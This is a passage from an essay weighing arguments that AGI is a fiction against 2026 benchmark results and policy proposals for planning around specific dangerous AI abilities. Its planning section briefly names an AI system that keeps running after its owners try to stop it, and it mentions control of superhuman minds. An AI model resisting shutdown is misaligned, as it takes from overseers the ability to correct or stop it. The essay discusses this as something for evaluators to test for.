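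Heaven's comparison has some merit, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their dates by years in both directions. Nobody can disprove the claim that AGI will arrive at some unspecified time, but the project's current forecast names a milestone and a year, so people will be able to tell if it is wrong.

O'Sullivan also worries that when people treat AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and concede that a few technologists will decide the future. Official planning can encourage this by making AGI look more certain than it is. In September 2026 the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, whose own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Even if Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean only AI, a voter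 who hears these names could easily conclude that superintelligence is on its way.

A plan doesn't have to treat AGI as inevitable, though. The bill by Sanders and Casar is a plan to prevent it. Governments could also avoid much of the effect by naming the abilities they are worried about, such as hacking.

Gebru and Torres argue that AGI cannot be properly tested, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will normally use it. For example, a bridge has a maximum load and a drug has a list of uses. But some developers describe AGI as an algorithm that can learn and act "in any environment", so it has no normal conditions to test it under. On this view, preparing safety tests for AGI is hopeless, and engineers should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

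This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could certify an AGI as safe for every use. Testers can still look for particular dangers in a general system, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. Finding a danger is easier than proving there is none. The objection is strongest as an argument against building AGI at all, but that argument assumes somebody might succeed in building it.

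The alternatives these critics favor depend on what they think is going wrong. Bender and Hanna tell people to ask what a product really automates, how it has been evaluated and who benefits, and to refuse or ridicule products that don't hold up. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2023) called claims of imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed" and advised leaders to concentrate on problems that develop gradually from existing AI. Togelius worries more about a society that leaves so much thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence.

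A person can oppose long-range planning without thinking AGI is a fiction. In Noema, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors wrote that unknowns multiply so quickly in forecasts of the further future that planning around them is impractical. That same year, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI already existed.

### Test results in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to find out by trial what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the environments. ARC Prize keeps the environments it uses for verified scores off the internet, so a model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

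| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at the time | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, carries out its moves and helps determine how much of the earlier game the model can still use. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can consider at one time. A model that loses what it has learned about a game must work it out again, so better record-keeping can raise the score without any change to the model.

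ARC Prize uses GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score when it compares models, since earlier models didn't have OpenAI's features. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what the model and its software can do together, as long as those features help with other long tasks too. OpenAI said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

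Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, consists of problems at the level of mathematical research. The best score was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

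Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to distrust such scores. They discuss SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version that includes private code, the leading models scored only about 23% at first. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath also addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

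These faults can make scores too low as well as too high. Memorised answers raise a model's score, but some of the faulty tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions. Memorising also can't explain a proof of something nobody had proved before, such as Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, if it holds up.

Outside tests with clear answers, AI still does much worse. In a test of AI research agents by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers rejected both results, and a further run with a newer model on one of the two questions had much the same outcome. OpenAI's "automated research intern" needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

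This evidence matters most for people who think that AGI is possible but not with present methods. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes one of them, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, as saying that today's technology "is not sufficient to get there". According to the New York Times report it draws on, many scientists think AGI needs a new idea, which could come tomorrow but would then take the industry years to develop. Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and that engineers should combine them with software that reasons by explicit rules.

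Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, which counts against Marcus's side because the test consists of unfamiliar cases. In his side's favour are the failures in open-ended research, and Marcus could also point out that the highest score needed special software around the model. On balance, the evidence has weakened the claim that present methods are near their limit, but it hasn't shown that they will reach human level in every field.

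The same results hardly affect the impossibility arguments. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and they admit that failed benchmarks don't prove this, because a benchmark tests only particular machines. A success on a benchmark doesn't disprove it either. But they also predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep renewing and can't train for. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test, and the results so far count against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that developers have learned to prepare for this kind of game, and only a new kind of test would show whether that is true. The position of van Rooij and her colleagues is even harder to test, because they would call a successful system a decoy.

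Scores also can't show that AGI is a coherent idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were sceptical of the ARC tests before these results because they expected the tests to become one more contest for the top score. Scores don't show why companies talk about AGI either, though they do make it harder to claim that the talk has no basis.

### Whether AGI has arrived

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, says AGI will exist when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. By that standard, a perfect score on one test isn't enough, because someone may be able to write another that AI fails, as has already happened with ARC. The best models score about 98% on the first version, but they scored almost nothing on the third when it came out.

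People who think AGI is here call this moving the goalposts, and Tegmark makes the same complaint about people who deny that AGI is possible. The complaint is fair when someone changes the standard only after a machine has met it, but new tests are part of Chollet's standard from the start. Its drawback for planners is that AI could become very dangerous while people can still think of some easy task it fails.

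In early September 2026, Marcus denied that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as reported in Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. The same month, LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy. Landgrebe and Smith repeated their claim in October, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, argues that AI researchers mistake their products for theories of the mind, or for minds. None of the sceptics named here seems to have changed position on the main point. Hinton, who had never thought AGI was a fiction, did change his forecast. In a 2023 remark quoted by Tegmark, he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less.

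Van Rooij, Bender and Hanna have little reason to change their minds over a test score, because their arguments aren't about scores. LeCun and Marcus make testable claims, so they would be more persuasive if they said which result would convince them that language models are enough. People who expect AGI soon should likewise say what would convince them that it is far away.

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that AGI existed by 2023, its arrival caused no catastrophe. This is another reason for planners to pay more attention to what systems can do than to whether they are called AGI.

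### Planning without the word AGI

People can state the concern about AGI without using the term. A planner can ask when an AI system will be able to break into well-defended computers without help, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, do AI research without supervision, or keep running after its owners try to stop it. Evaluators can test for each of these abilities, and if-then commitments already use some of them as triggers.

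This approach gives Blili-Hamelin and colleagues the specific goals they ask for, and it makes Kelly's objection irrelevant, because nobody needs a single scale of intelligence to check whether a system can hack. It also answers part of van Rooij's argument, because the attack on Hugging Face was real even if the agents behind it were decoys in her sense. But people can list only the dangers they have thought of. Abilities that are harmless separately could also be dangerous together, and a planner who tests them one at a time may miss this.

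The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023) that governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree before planning for superintelligent AI. He accepted that it might take centuries or never come, and that methods for securing today's language models might be useless against it. But he thought even a small chance of it was enough reason to take it seriously.

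Since a superintelligence would have no body, Kallenborn expects it to do harm through people or machines connected to it. He therefore wants governments to protect the facilities it could use to do the most damage, such as biological laboratories, the systems that control nuclear weapons and even planetary defence systems. He also recommends regular surveys of progress, compulsory reports when a developer reaches certain benchmarks, and a plan prepared in advance for each one. The benchmarks could include dangerous abilities such as helping a non-expert to make a new chemical or biological weapon. Independent laboratories could check a company's claim to have built AGI and report to Congress. He wants legislatures to debate whether to slow AI down, so that the argument isn't left to technologists on social media.

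His claim about small chances needs a limit, for the reasons that apply to Pascal's mugging. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, she puts the chance that it causes human extinction this century at 0.4%, the superforecasters' figure for AI. Her overall estimate is then 1% of 0.4%, or 1 in 25,000. That is still above the earlier break-even point of 1 in 80,000 for a $10 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk. The programme would be worth its cost unless she were more than 99.7% sure that AGI is impossible, and van Rooij's proof can't justify that much confidence, given the gap Guerzhoy found. But her estimate is far below the 2.5% at which the programme would compete with the best health charities, so she could reasonably give her own money to them.

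Kallenborn goes too far when he says that a head start of hundreds of years might not be enough. People in 1700 could have done nothing useful about AI, and Ord's point about near-sightedness applies to anyone who tries to plan centuries ahead. Kallenborn's practical proposals don't depend on that claim. Even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, biological laboratories and nuclear controls need protection from terrorists and accidents, and governments would benefit from knowing which AI systems can hack. But research on how to control a mind far beyond any human one would be wasted if such a mind could never exist.
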